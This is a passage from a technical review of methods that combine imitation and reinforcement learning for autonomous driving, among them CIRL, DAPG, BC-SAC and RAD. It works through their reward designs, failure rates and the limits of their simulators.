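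CIRL did no reinforcement learning in Town 2, so it cannot have learned that town's roads that way. Reinforcement learning in Town 1 plausibly trained it to recover from bad positions, which works much the same way in either town. If so, the training helped by reducing policy-induced shift, and this benefit carried over to a new town.

Yet CIRL did better in a new town with new weather than in a new town with the training weather, although two changes should be harder than one. The new weather was cloudy daytime and soft rain at sunset, while the training weather included daytime rain, so the new conditions may have been easier to see in. In a separate test in hard rain at sunset, CIRL completed 56% of navigation routes in Town 1 and 5% in Town 2. The comparison with imitation is also imprecise, because the imitation scores come from the published baseline and not from the cloned policy that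 CIRL started with. Extending reinforcement learning to 500,000 steps did not significantly improve performance in unseen conditions, and Liang and colleagues suggest training in more varied environments instead.

These tests are far easier than those in use in 2026. The original CARLA benchmark allowed collisions, and its time limit was long enough for the car to finish the route at 10 km/h. Bench2Drive is stricter, and its routes contain difficult encounters with other traffic. In *MindDrive*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported a 58% success rate on Bench2Drive for a vision-language-action model with a 3-billion-parameter language model. This model, too, was trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning in CARLA.

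### Keeping demonstrations in use

CIRL stops using the demonstrations after the first stage. Three earlier algorithms, none designed for driving, use demonstrations for longer during training.

DQfD, which Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, introduced for Atari games, stores demonstrations permanently in the replay buffer. The policy's own experience gets overwritten when the buffer is full, but the demonstrations never do. The network estimates $Q$ for each of 18 possible actions and normally picks the highest. Since recordings do not show where most actions lead, some untried actions will have high estimates by accident. DQfD therefore adds a margin loss on the demonstrations,

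$$\max_a\big[Q(s,a)+m(a_E,a)\big]-Q(s,a_E),$$

where $a_E$ is the demonstrator's action and $m$ is zero for that action and a positive margin for any other. In a driving example, let braking, which the expert chose, have an estimate of 5, and let accelerating, which nobody tried, have an estimate of 8. With a margin of 1, the loss is 4, and it reaches zero only when braking leads by at least 1. DQfD scored higher than the same kind of algorithm without demonstrations in 41 of 42 games over the first million steps, and the other algorithm needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. In 14 games DQfD surpassed the best demonstration.

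*Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards* (Vecerik, Hester and colleagues, 2017) did the same for continuous actions with DDPGfD. A robot arm had to insert objects such as a plug or a clip, and it received a reward of 10 only on success. Every successful demonstration ends with the rewarded step, so the critic can learn that step's value immediately and propagate it to earlier steps. A single demonstration was enough to learn the clip task in simulation.

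In driving, the starting weights seem to matter more than the stored demonstrations. Liang and colleagues found no noticeable difference when they added demonstrations to CIRL's replay buffer. DDPGfD, which they ran without a cloned starting policy, still drove badly after several days of simulated driving.

DAPG, the method of Rajeswaran and colleagues, starts from a cloned policy and adds an imitation term that fades. In their hammering task, the clone could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. Demonstrations of the swing become useful only after the policy has learned to hold the hammer properly, by which time a method that used them only for the starting weights has lost that information. DAPG changes the weights in the direction

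$$\sum_{(s,a)\sim\pi}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)\;+\;\lambda_0\lambda_1^{k}A_{\max}\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

The first sum makes the policy's own actions more or less likely according to their advantage. The second makes the demonstrated actions more likely, with a weight based on $A_{\max}$, the largest advantage in the current batch. With $\lambda_0=0.1$ and $\lambda_1=0.95$, the factor in front of $A_{\max}$ starts at 0.1 and falls to 0.008 by iteration $k=50$. The demonstrations therefore guide early training, and the policy can still surpass them later, which a permanent imitation term might prevent.

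With 25 demonstrations per task, DAPG learned to hammer in the equivalent of 6 hours of robot time and to move objects in just under 6. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations took 50 hours for hammering and 98 for moving objects, even with carefully designed intermediate rewards. The driving result probably differs because lane following is repetitive, so a cloned policy soon encounters most of the situations in the demonstrations, whereas the robot hand must master one stage of a task before it can practise the next.

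### Forgetting and the untrained critic

A good starting policy can also get worse. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, explain how a policy can lose a skill before it reaches the situations that require it. For example, a cloned policy may handle roundabouts well but, because of earlier mistakes, rarely reach the one at the end of its route. Nearly all the updates then come from the first few streets. Because the same weights control the car everywhere, these updates also change its behaviour at the roundabout, with no reward to correct it. Once the car reaches the roundabout regularly, the policy may have to learn to handle it again.

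Their experiments used video games and a simulated robot arm. In the dungeon game NetHack, a policy cloned from a rule-based program scored just over 5,000 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the policy worse, and it did not recover. Adding a Kullback–Leibler penalty for departing from the clone in situations that the policy currently visited raised the score to over 10,000. The same penalty failed in tasks where the pretrained policy had learned only the later stages, because it forced the learner to copy meaningless actions in the early ones. In those tasks, applying the penalty to stored situations where the pretrained policy performed well worked better.

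Forgetting also affects recent driving models. Fu and colleagues found that more rounds of reinforcement learning lowered the success rate of a smaller MindDrive model from 55% to 45%, and they attribute the drop to forgetting. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes severe forgetting when reinforcement learning updates a whole planner and presents a method that reduced it by 41%.

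The critic can cause damage much sooner. Cloning trains an actor but no critic, so the critic usually starts with random weights. DDPG updates the actor towards actions that the critic scores higher, and a random critic may happen to score steering left from the middle of the lane higher than driving straight. The first updates can then ruin good driving before the critic has learned anything. CIRL's actor had a learning rate one hundredth of the critic's, which probably limited the damage.

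*PIRLNav* (Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on a virtual robot that searches unfamiliar homes for an object. A policy cloned from 20,000 human demonstrations succeeded 52.0% of the time. When it was trained further using PPO and a new critic, its success rate dropped rapidly at first and eventually reached only 53.6%. Freezing the actor until the critic had learned to evaluate it raised the final rate to 56.7%. Combining this with a gradual increase in the actor's learning rate and a decrease in the critic's raised it to 61.9%.

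The choice of demonstrations also had a lasting effect. Ramrakhya and colleagues took three clones with equal success in the training homes and refined each with reinforcement learning. In new homes, the clone of human demonstrations then succeeded 66.1% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the clone of an automatic exploration program and 43.6% for the clone of shortest paths. The shortest paths relied on a map that the robot did not have, so copying them taught it little about searching. A clone's success rate therefore doesn't fully measure how good a starting point it is.

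Researchers still disagree about how best to introduce the critic. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the cloned actor and briefly trains a new critic before new trials begin. In its robot-manipulation tasks, however, results generally improved when the critic influenced the actor during this warm-up. The actor's loss also contains an imitation term, which may explain why an undertrained critic did not harm it. In *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* (2025), such a term removed the initial drop but could limit final performance by discouraging exploration.

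### Switching between imitated driving styles

Another way to protect cloned skills is to leave them unchanged and use reinforcement learning only to decide when to apply them. *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving* (Cao, Bıyık and colleagues, 2020) develops this approach for situations where a small change calls for a completely different action. If an oncoming car slows down, for example, turning left across its path may be safe, but if it speeds up slightly, the only safe choice is to wait. A single network trained on both responses tends to blend them.

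The H-ReIL system clones a timid and an aggressive driving style separately. A higher-level policy, trained with PPO, then chooses which one to use for the next several time steps. Its reward has only two terms, a small penalty for each time step and a very large one for a collision, because the cloned styles already produce smooth steering and braking. Exploration is also much easier because the policy chooses between two competent styles instead of searching every possible combination of steering and throttle.

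Cao and colleagues tested five scenarios, including a left turn with an oncoming car hidden behind a truck, a car ahead that brakes abruptly, and a merge that another driver tries to prevent. In 100 CARLA test runs per scenario, H-ReIL collided less often than a single policy cloned from both styles, and about as often as the timid style. It also reached its destination sooner than either. In simpler simulations, it usually chose the timid style where a collision was likely and the aggressive one elsewhere. For the merge, 49 people rated recorded drives on a seven-point scale and significantly preferred H-ReIL to the single cloned policy and to each style alone.

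Cao and colleagues designed the scenarios by hand, usually with just one other car, whose behaviour they chose to make a collision likely. They also weighted the time and collision penalties so that always using the same style would not be the best solution, which favours a method that switches. However well it learns to switch, H-ReIL cannot perform a manoeuvre that neither style contains, such as reversing out of a blocked lane.

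## Imitation and safety rewards in one objective (BC-SAC)

CIRL stops using demonstrations once reinforcement learning begins, and DAPG phases them out. BC-SAC, which Lu and colleagues developed at Waymo, uses demonstrations and rewards together throughout training. It also uses much more driving data, with over 100,000 miles from San Francisco compared with CIRL's 14 hours in a simulator.

### The actor and the critic

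The name combines behaviour cloning (BC) with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement-learning algorithm for continuous actions. Like DDPG, the algorithm in CIRL, SAC trains an actor and a critic. Instead of adding noise to a single action, though, the SAC actor outputs a mean and a spread for steering and acceleration, and its objective includes a bonus for keeping the spread wide. BC-SAC adds a cloning term, so the actor maximises

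$$\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)+\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over actions. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, and $\lambda$ is the weight on imitation.

The critic learns exactly as in SAC. After a step in which the car took action $a$ in state $s$, received reward $r$ and arrived in state $s'$, training moves $Q(s,a)$ towards

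$$r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\bar Q(s',a')-\log\pi(a'\mid s')\big],$$

where $\bar Q$ is an older copy of the critic and $-\log\pi$ is the bonus for less predictable actions. Suppose the reward is −0.6, the older copy estimates −2 from the next state onwards, and $\gamma$ is 0.92. Leaving the bonus aside, the target is $-0.6+0.92\times(-2)=-2.44$. The target contains no imitation term, so $Q$ reflects safety but not whether the driving looks human.

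Lu and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.92, which is low for driving. If the policy acts 15 times a second, the rate of the recordings, a penalty one second ahead counts 29% as much as an immediate one, and a penalty three seconds ahead counts 2%. The critic can train the policy to keep clear of nearby obstacles, but the policy presumably has to learn to look further ahead from the demonstrations.

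The recordings show where the car went, not how the driver moved the wheel and pedals. Lu and colleagues therefore search for the steering and acceleration that would take a simple model of the car from one recorded position to the next. The cloning term trains the policy to copy these reconstructed actions.

Training alternates between the two terms, with one imitation update at half the learning rate after every eight reinforcement updates. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) found that alternating can behave differently from adding the losses in a lap-driving task. When a single loss combined imitation and safety, raising the safety weight from 0.1 to 10 slowed laps from 5.136 to 5.209 seconds and increased violations. With alternating steps, a higher safety weight cut violations from 137 to 13 out of 1,080 and barely affected lap times. The safety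 steps in that experiment copied a safety filter's corrections, so the result may not apply to reinforcement learning.

### A reward for keeping clear

The reward has two terms. The collision term is

$$R_{\text{collision}}=\min(d-1,\ 0),$$

where $d$ is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle and 1 m is the default offset. A car 0.4 m from another receives $\min(0.4-1,\,0)=-0.6$ at that time step. At contact the reward is −1, and from 1 m outwards it is 0. The off-road term is

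$$R_{\text{off-road}}=\mathrm{clip}(-1-e,\ -2,\ 0),$$

where $e$ is the distance to the road edge, negative on the road and positive beyond it. A car 0.4 m inside the edge has $e=-0.4$ and again receives −0.6. Half a metre beyond the edge it receives −1.5, and from one metre beyond it receives the minimum of −2. The total reward is the sum, so a car squeezing between a van and the road edge with 0.4 m on each side gets −1.2.

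Because the penalty starts before contact, the policy can learn from near misses as well as crashes. Lu and colleagues also tested a simpler reward of −1 for a collision or for leaving the road and 0 otherwise, which led to more failures. Using small offsets and giving the two terms similar weights both helped.

The reward does not depend on lanes, traffic lights or progress, so a car standing still on an empty road gets the highest possible reward. These omissions are deliberate, because imitation is meant to teach the policy everything except safety. The reward is meant to become the main training signal where demonstrations are scarce.

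### Ranking ten-second segments by difficulty

Lu and colleagues cut the recordings into ten-second segments, 6.4 million for training and 10,000 for testing. They put all of a vehicle's drives from one day in the same set so that the test set would not contain near-copies of training scenes. The policy controls the recording car in log replay, using vehicle positions, the road layout, traffic light states and a route.

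Most of this driving is uneventful. For *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) inspected a random sample of Waymo's data and estimated that only the recording car moved in half of it. In another quarter, other road users moved but were not necessarily close enough to matter. Bronstein's team built a classifier to find the remaining cases, and Lu and colleagues adopted it.

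The classifier was trained on data from the routine testing of Waymo's planners. Engineers replay recorded segments with a planner under development in control, and people review the collisions and near misses. The reviews produced 5,600 segments with a bad outcome and 80,000 without one. A separate network turns each segment into two overhead pictures, one of the car's path and one of the road and other traffic, and compresses them into a list of numbers. From these numbers, the classifier predicts whether a planner would have a bad outcome. Its score can rank segments, but it is not a true probability, because bad outcomes are far more common in the training data than on the road.

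Lu and colleagues applied this ranking to a separate collection of 4 million segments and formed training sets from the hardest 1% (40,000 segments), 10% (400,000) and 50% (2 million), with matching test sets. They used difficulty as a proxy for rarity, reasoning that difficult situations are generally less frequent. The proxy is imperfect, since a deserted street with an unusual layout may be rare but easy, and a busy street with double-parked cars may be hard but familiar.

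### Failure rates after training on the hardest tenth

For the comparison, Lu and colleagues trained policies with two forms of imitation, ordinary cloning and MGAIL (model-based generative adversarial imitation learning). In MGAIL, a second network learns to distinguish the policy's drives from recorded ones, and the policy learns to produce drives that the network can't distinguish. Training runs in closed loop, so the policy practises from positions it reached itself, but it receives no explicit penalty for crashing.

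All four methods did best overall when trained on the hardest 10% of segments. The table gives the percentage of test segments with a collision or road departure, averaged over three training runs. Route progress is the distance covered relative to the recorded driver, measured on all segments.

| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All segments | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
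| Cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98.1% |
| MGAIL | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 96.6% |
| SAC | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71.1% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 87.6% |

The headline figures come from the hardest 1%, where BC-SAC reduces failures by $1-2.59/4.21=38\%$ compared with MGAIL, $1-2.59/4.33=40\%$ compared with SAC, and 55% compared with ordinary cloning. On the 1,200 test segments, BC-SAC has about 31 failures and MGAIL about 51. The exact size of this gap is uncertain because MGAIL's result varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points.

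The choice of training data mattered about as much as adding the reward. MGAIL trained on all segments failed on 7.28% of the hardest 1%. Training it on only the hardest 10% cut this by 42%, to 4.21%, without adding the reward. The same change reduced BC-SAC's failures by 30%, from 3.72% to 2.59%.

The smallest training set gives the clearest support for the division of labour between imitation and reward. When the training data was cut from 6.4 million segments to the 40,000 hardest, cloning's failure rate on all segments rose from 4.35% to 6.85%, while BC-SAC's hardly changed, going from 3.35% to 3.38%. The reward evidently made up for the missing demonstrations in safety, but not in progress. BC-SAC's progress dropped from 95% to 75% and varied widely between runs.

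### Ordinary driving and slower progress

Across all segments, MGAIL had a lower failure rate than BC-SAC (2.45% against 2.81%). The gap is about as large as the variation between runs, so it could be due to chance. The gap was larger when both methods trained on all the data (2.48% against 3.35%). Since most driving is ordinary, a fleet operator comparing the two policies by total failures would have had no reason to prefer BC-SAC.

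Surprisingly, BC-SAC also failed more often on all segments than on the hardest half. The two test sets come from different collections, so the comparison is rough, but if they came from the same one, BC-SAC would have to fail on 3.86% of the easier half, more than twice its rate on the harder half. Training on hard segments probably explains part of the difference. Bronstein and colleagues found that an MGAIL policy trained only on the hardest tenth of segments left the road and the route more often on the easiest ones. Their lowest overall failure rate came from a schedule that began with all difficulties and gradually favoured hard segments.

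But the training data cannot be the whole explanation. When trained on all segments, cloning and MGAIL failed less often on the full test set than on its hardest half, as expected, but SAC and BC-SAC still failed more often on the full set. Both receive the safety reward, and both drive more slowly than the recorded drivers, which is dangerous when a replayed car is behind them, because it cannot brake. In the many segments without other moving traffic, leaving the road may be the more likely problem.

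BC-SAC covered 87.6% of the recorded distance, compared with 98.1% for cloning. Some of its safety advantage could come from moving less, since a car that travels a shorter distance in ten seconds meets fewer hazards. Lu and colleagues do not report progress on the hardest 1%, but if it matched the figures in the table, BC-SAC would still have 32% fewer failures than MGAIL per unit of distance, so slower driving would explain only a small part of the 38% reduction.

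Progress is also the easiest part of the trade-off to adjust. In ablations on a tenth of the hard training set, Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress made the car travel considerably further with little loss of safety, while a large one led to more failures. An intermediate imitation weight worked best, and failures increased when either imitation or reward dominated. They chose this balance by trial and error, which they list as a limitation. The main results come from a policy without a progress reward, so they do not show how safe BC-SAC would be at the speed of a human driver.

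### Whether reinforcement learning needed the demonstrations

The SAC baseline was at a disadvantage because, without demonstrations, it had no incentive to move. It covered only 71% of the recorded distance. In one animation that Lu and colleagues published, SAC slows down inside a junction and the car behind runs into it, while BC-SAC keeps a suitable speed. SAC also chose extreme steering and acceleration more often, which made it swerve and speed up abruptly.

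A better reward fixes much of this. In *V-Max*, Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues (2025) trained SAC policies on Waymo's public motion dataset, also in log replay. When the reward only penalized collisions, leaving the road and running red lights, their policy covered 79% of the distance the recorded driver did. Adding a small bonus for progress and a penalty for leaving the route raised this to 165% (a policy can drive further than the recorded driver) and reduced collisions from 2.21% to 1.76%.

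Charraut and colleagues also built their own version of BC-SAC. It collided in 2.16% of segments, compared with 1.74% for SAC alone. SAC also left the road less often and travelled further. They spent most of their tuning effort on SAC and reported only the best of three runs for each method, so the comparison favours SAC. The result still weakens the case that reinforcement learning needs demonstrations to drive safely, at least when the reward covers progress and the simulator is fast enough for 25 million training steps.

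The case that demonstrations make the driving human-like is stronger, but the cloning term has a weakness here too. In *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop*, Zhang, Tu and colleagues point out that it guides the policy only in situations the expert visited. Once the car drifts into other situations, the reward can teach it to avoid a crash, but nothing teaches it to drive like a person. Their alternative, RTR, lets the policy drive a whole scene and penalises its distance from the recorded paths at every step, so imitation continues to correct the policy after it drifts. RTR also penalises collisions and leaving the road.

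Zhang and colleagues tested this on simulated highway traffic, with a cloning-plus-reward baseline modelled on BC-SAC. The baseline committed fewer infractions than cloning but still did not drive realistically. They also measured realism by using each method's simulated traffic to train a model that predicts how real vehicles will move. The model's error in final position was 9.06 m when trained on traffic from the baseline, 2.44 m on traffic from plain cloning and 1.58 m on traffic from RTR. By this measure, adding a reward to cloning made the traffic less realistic. However, RTR's training set had only 465 recorded snippets, so the reward may have dominated the baseline more than it did at Waymo.

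### Collisions with cars that cannot react

Lu and colleagues sorted a sample of 80 failures on hard segments by cause, with 40 from each method. The counts therefore show what kinds of failure each method had, but not how often it failed.

| Cause of failure | BC-SAC | MGAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping an object at the side | 8 | 16 |
| Driving into another vehicle | 7 | 8 |
| Leaving the road | 2 | 8 |
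| Running a red light | 1 | 2 |
| Entering another lane | 7 | 0 |
| Hit by a replayed road user | 15 | 6 |

BC-SAC clipped objects and left the road less often, and these are the failures its reward penalises most directly. Lu and colleagues suggest that MGAIL is insensitive to minor contact because a drive can look almost perfectly human and still scrape a parked car. The seven lane failures point to a gap in BC-SAC's reward, which measures distances to vehicles and road edges but does not penalise being in the wrong lane.

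In the largest group of failures, a replayed road user hit the car after the car had departed from the recording. A human driver might have braked in many of these cases. If we leave this group out and apply the remaining proportions to the failure rates on the hardest 1%, BC-SAC fails on about 1.6% of segments and MGAIL on 3.6%. BC-SAC's advantage would then grow to 55%, although 40 failures per method are too few for a precise estimate.

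More recent evidence supports treating these collisions separately. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four end-to-end planners on the same scenes with replayed and with reacting traffic. Under log replay, 195 of 656 drives ended in a collision that was not the planner's fault, almost always because another car hit the planner's car from behind. With reacting traffic, only nine did. Collisions that were the planner's fault rose from 113 to 139, a change within the margin of error. Log replay therefore exaggerates the total number of crashes but does not hide a planner's own mistakes. Whether the reacting cars behave like real ones remains untested.

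The effect on training is harder to judge, because a policy can adapt to the simulator's flaws. In log replay, BC-SAC never learns that another driver might make room for it or that a pedestrian might step back. Lu and colleagues expected the imitation term to keep the car close enough to the recording that the traffic would stay plausible, but the 15 collisions show that this did not always work.

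*DriveMLP* (2026) still uses log replay because its reward compares the car with the recorded driver, whose path would stop being a valid reference if the other vehicles reacted. BC-SAC's reward measures only distances, so it could work with reacting traffic, which Lu and colleagues propose as future work. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) found that training with reacting traffic helped most in the first seconds of a drive, while training with replayed traffic led to fewer collisions between four and six seconds. An equal mix of the two gave the most reliable results.

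### Rare situations in a familiar city

BC-SAC's gains on hard segments were measured in rare situations, not novel conditions. The training and test drives took place in the same city, and the hardest tenth of the training data includes tens of thousands of segments as difficult as those in the hardest test. A driver getting out of a double-parked car is rare in an average hour of San Francisco traffic, but the policy may have trained on many such encounters.

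Lu and colleagues did not separate the causes of the improvement, so it is unclear how much came from reducing policy-induced shift. Charraut and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They randomly disturbed the car during its first ten time steps to put it in positions the recorded driver had not reached. The share of segments completed without a collision, leaving the road or running a red light fell from 85% to 35% for their cloned policy, but only from 97% to 95% for SAC. Closed-loop training helped the car recover, although the cloned policy was poorly tuned and they did not run this test on BC-SAC.

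SAC policies trained on Waymo's public data, from San Francisco and Phoenix, completed 97% of segments in that data but 88% in nuPlan, which covers four other cities. Their collision rate hardly changed, so most of the additional failures must have been red-light violations. These could reflect differences in how the two datasets record traffic lights as much as differences between the cities.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing novel conditions. They held out 11 families of dangerous highway situations with road layouts and driver behaviour that were not in the training data, such as a car stopping completely on the highway. RTR collided in 5.0% of cases, compared with 11.8% for closed-loop imitation without a reward. However, RTR had also trained on other artificial emergencies, which may explain as much of the improvement as the reward does.

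BC-SAC also did not handle perception. Its inputs came from the recording car's perception system, which had already turned sensor data into vehicles, lanes and traffic lights. If that system missed a fallen branch, the branch was absent from the simulation, and the policy could drive through it without a penalty. Lu and colleagues do not mention whether the simulator hid objects that the policy's car could not have seen. If it did not, a cyclist visible from the original path would have stayed visible even when the policy's car was behind a van. Later systems combine imitation and reward using camera images, so their policies have to deal with perception errors as well. BC-SAC was a research policy in simulation, and its failure rates do not describe the system in Waymo's robotaxis.

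## Training by trial and error in reconstructed streets (RAD)

BC-SAC combined imitation with a safety reward on recorded streets, but its inputs were the positions of vehicles and lanes, which a simulator can easily update after every action. A camera-based policy needs new images each time. If it steers half a metre further left than the recorded driver did, no photograph exists of what its cameras would see. A game engine like CARLA's can draw the view, but not realistically, and trial and error on real roads would be dangerous and expensive. One cheaper option is to train a teacher that needs no images and let the camera-based policy copy it. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a camera-based policy directly, by reconstructing recorded streets in three dimensions and rendering the missing views.

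### Rendering a street from new positions

RAD uses 3D Gaussian splatting, a technique that Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues (2023), in *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering*, introduced for photographs of static scenes. Software first works out where each camera was and locates points in space that appear in several photographs. Each point becomes a Gaussian, a soft-edged ellipsoid with a position, size, orientation, opacity and a colour that can vary with the viewing direction. To render an image from any position, the algorithm projects the ellipsoids onto the image, sorts them by distance and blends them from front to back. The colour of a pixel is

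$$C=\sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i\prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j),$$

where $c_i$ is the colour of the $i$-th ellipsoid from the front and $\alpha_i$ is its opacity at that pixel. If the nearest ellipsoid has an opacity of 0.6 and the next 0.5, they contribute 60% and 20% of the colour, and the remaining 20% comes from whatever lies behind them.

During training, the software renders the scene from the original camera positions, compares the results with the photographs and adjusts the ellipsoids to reduce the difference. It also periodically copies small ellipsoids where detail is missing, splits large ones that cover too much and deletes those that are almost transparent. After 35 to 45 minutes of training, a scene contains one to five million ellipsoids. Kerbl and colleagues rendered more than 130 images a second on one graphics processor, while the best earlier method took about ten seconds per image.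 At these speeds, rendering the views for a car with six cameras takes less than 0.05 seconds after every action, instead of about a minute.

The images are reliable only near the recorded path. A car that makes a single pass down a street photographs each surface from a narrow range of angles. So an ellipsoid at the wrong depth can cover the right pixels from every recorded position, and the mistake is visible only from the side. Kerbl and colleagues also found that the optimisation can produce completely wrong colours when the photographs miss some viewing directions.

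In *ReconDreamer#*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this degradation using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of rendered and real images and is lower when they are more alike. They tested Street Gaussians, a version for driving scenes that models moving vehicles separately from the static background. On one dataset, its FID was 14.6 on the recorded path, 66.3 at 2 m to the side and 80.7 at 3 m. Their method repairs the shifted views with a generative video model and uses them to improve the reconstruction. It reduced the FID at 2 m to 52.7, still about four times its value on the path. A repaired image can also look convincing but be wrong, because the video model has to generate whatever the cameras did not record.

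### Perception, imitation and reinforcement

RAD trains its policy in three stages, using 2,000 hours of human driving. In the first stage, the network learns to find lanes, road boundaries, traffic signals and other road users in images from several cameras. In the second, it learns to imitate the drivers' actions. The layers that detect the map and other road users stay fixed during the second and third stages, because the goals of perception and planning can conflict.

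The third stage alternates between PPO and imitation. Gao and colleagues selected 4,305 recordings of dense traffic with a high risk of collision and reconstructed each as a separate environment, using 3,968 for training and 337 for testing. Thirty-two copies of the policy drive in parallel, each in a randomly chosen environment, and the PPO steps train on their experience. The imitation steps use the original recordings of human driving. These contain real camera images, so they may also help keep the policy from adapting too closely to rendered ones.

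Each action covers half a second and combines one of 61 sideways movements, from 0.75 m left to 0.75 m right in steps of 2.5 cm, with one of 61 forward movements, from 0 to 15 m in steps of 25 cm. The policy chooses the two separately, so it needs 122 probabilities instead of the 3,721 needed for every combination. The group's earlier policy, VADv2, chose among 4,096 three-second paths, which Gao and colleagues describe in their conference slides as too many for reinforcement learning to explore easily. RAD's actions include no backward movement, so a car that has stopped too close to an obstacle cannot back away from it.

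### Four penalties, divided between steering and speed

The reward consists entirely of penalties. The car receives one if it

- hits a moving road user,
- hits a static obstacle, which the simulator detects when the car overlaps the obstacle's ellipsoids,
- strays more than 2 m from the nearest point on the human driver's path, or
- points more than 40° away from the human driver's direction at that point.

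Any of these events ends the drive. RAD assigns the first penalty to the choice of speed and the other three to steering:

$$r^{\text{speed}}=r_{\text{moving}},\qquad r^{\text{steer}}=r_{\text{static}}+r_{\text{position}}+r_{\text{heading}}.$$

Each part has its own critic and its own PPO objective. The advantage of an action also includes what happens after it. With $\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$, which measures how much better or worse a step turned out than the critic predicted, the advantage is

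$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

RAD sets $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=0.95$, so an unexpected collision three decisions later still counts $0.855^3\approx 63\%$ as much as an immediate one. If the car makes a decision every half-second, a penalty three seconds away keeps 53% of its weight in RAD, compared with about 2% in BC-SAC.

Dividing credit between steering and braking makes it easier to identify which part of an action was at fault, but it is a simplification. PPO gives no direct credit to steering for avoiding a moving car or to braking for stopping short of a wall.

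Because penalties are rare, Gao and colleagues added auxiliary objectives that specify which way the policy should correct. PPO makes the action that led to a crash less likely, while the auxiliary objective for a crash with a vehicle ahead shifts probability from all faster actions to all slower ones. For a collision from behind, the objective encourages acceleration instead. This makes sense in log replay, but it could teach a real car to speed up when it should rely on the other driver to slow down.

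Much of RAD's improvement depends on its auxiliary objectives, which encode hand-written knowledge about which way to correct a mistake. A policy trained by imitation alone collided in 22.9% of test scenes. Adding PPO without the auxiliary objectives raised the rate slightly, to 24.9%. Adding the objectives without PPO lowered it to 18.7%, and adding both lowered it to 8.9%.

### The threefold reduction in collisions

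Gao and colleagues compared RAD with three policies that learn only by imitation, all trained on the same amount of human driving. They tested the policies in closed loop in 337 reconstructed scenes kept out of reinforcement learning. VADv2 had the lowest collision rate of the three imitation policies, at 27.0% of scenes (about 91). RAD collided in 8.9% (about 30), which is the threefold reduction the paper reports. RAD also strayed too far from the human path or direction in 6.3% of scenes, compared with 24.3% for VADv2.

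VADv2 lacks reinforcement learning, but it also plans in longer steps than RAD, so RAD's own imitation-only version is a better comparison. That version collided in 22.9% of scenes, and adding reinforcement learning reduced collisions by 61%.

RAD's metrics do not include route progress, and it has no reward for moving forward. The two deviation measures use the nearest point on the human path, so a car could score well on both by driving very slowly. Imitation should discourage this, but more cautious driving could still explain some of the reduction in collisions, as it could for BC-SAC.

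### How much imitation to keep

Gao and colleagues varied the number of reinforcement steps per imitation step in the third stage to find the best balance. All versions had already learned to drive by imitation, including the one that had no further imitation in this stage. In the table, distance is the average distance from the human path, and jerk measures how abruptly the acceleration changes.

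| Reinforcement : imitation | Collisions | Excessive deviations | Distance | Forward jerk | Sideways jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 : 1 | 22.9% | 6.6% | 0.238 m | 3.93 | 0.103 |
| 2 : 1 | 13.7% | 5.9% | 0.274 m | 4.54 | 0.092 |
| 4 : 1 | 8.9% | 6.3% | 0.257 m | 4.50 | 0.082 |
| 8 : 1 | 12.5% | 8.4% | 0.323 m | 5.29 | 0.115 |
| 1 : 0 | 14.3% | 8.0% | 0.345 m | 4.20 | 0.085 |

The policy trained with imitation alone stayed closest to the human path and accelerated and braked most smoothly, but it collided more than two and a half times as often as the one trained with the 4:1 mixture. The policy trained with reinforcement alone strayed further from the path and exceeded the deviation limits more often. It also collided more often than the mixture policy, even though its reward is meant to prevent collisions. Human driving evidently provides information about safety that the reward's four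 penalties do not, such as how to slow down before a situation becomes dangerous.

The evidence for the exact ratio is weaker. The 4:1 and 8:1 policies differ by about 12 collisions in 337 scenes, and training the same policy again could change the result by a similar amount. Jerk doesn't follow a consistent trend either, since the 8:1 policy drove more roughly than the one trained with reinforcement learning alone. Gao and colleagues also compared the ratios on the same scenes they used for the main result, which gives the best-scoring ratio a small advantage.

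### How much recovery RAD can learn

RAD lets the policy practise recovering from its own errors, but only within a narrow corridor. Gao and colleagues end a drive after a large deviation because the simulator then usually produces noisy images that would harm training. The limit probably still allows deviations large enough to degrade the images. Liu and colleagues measured considerable deterioration in images 2 m from the path, although RAD's reconstructions may differ in quality from theirs.

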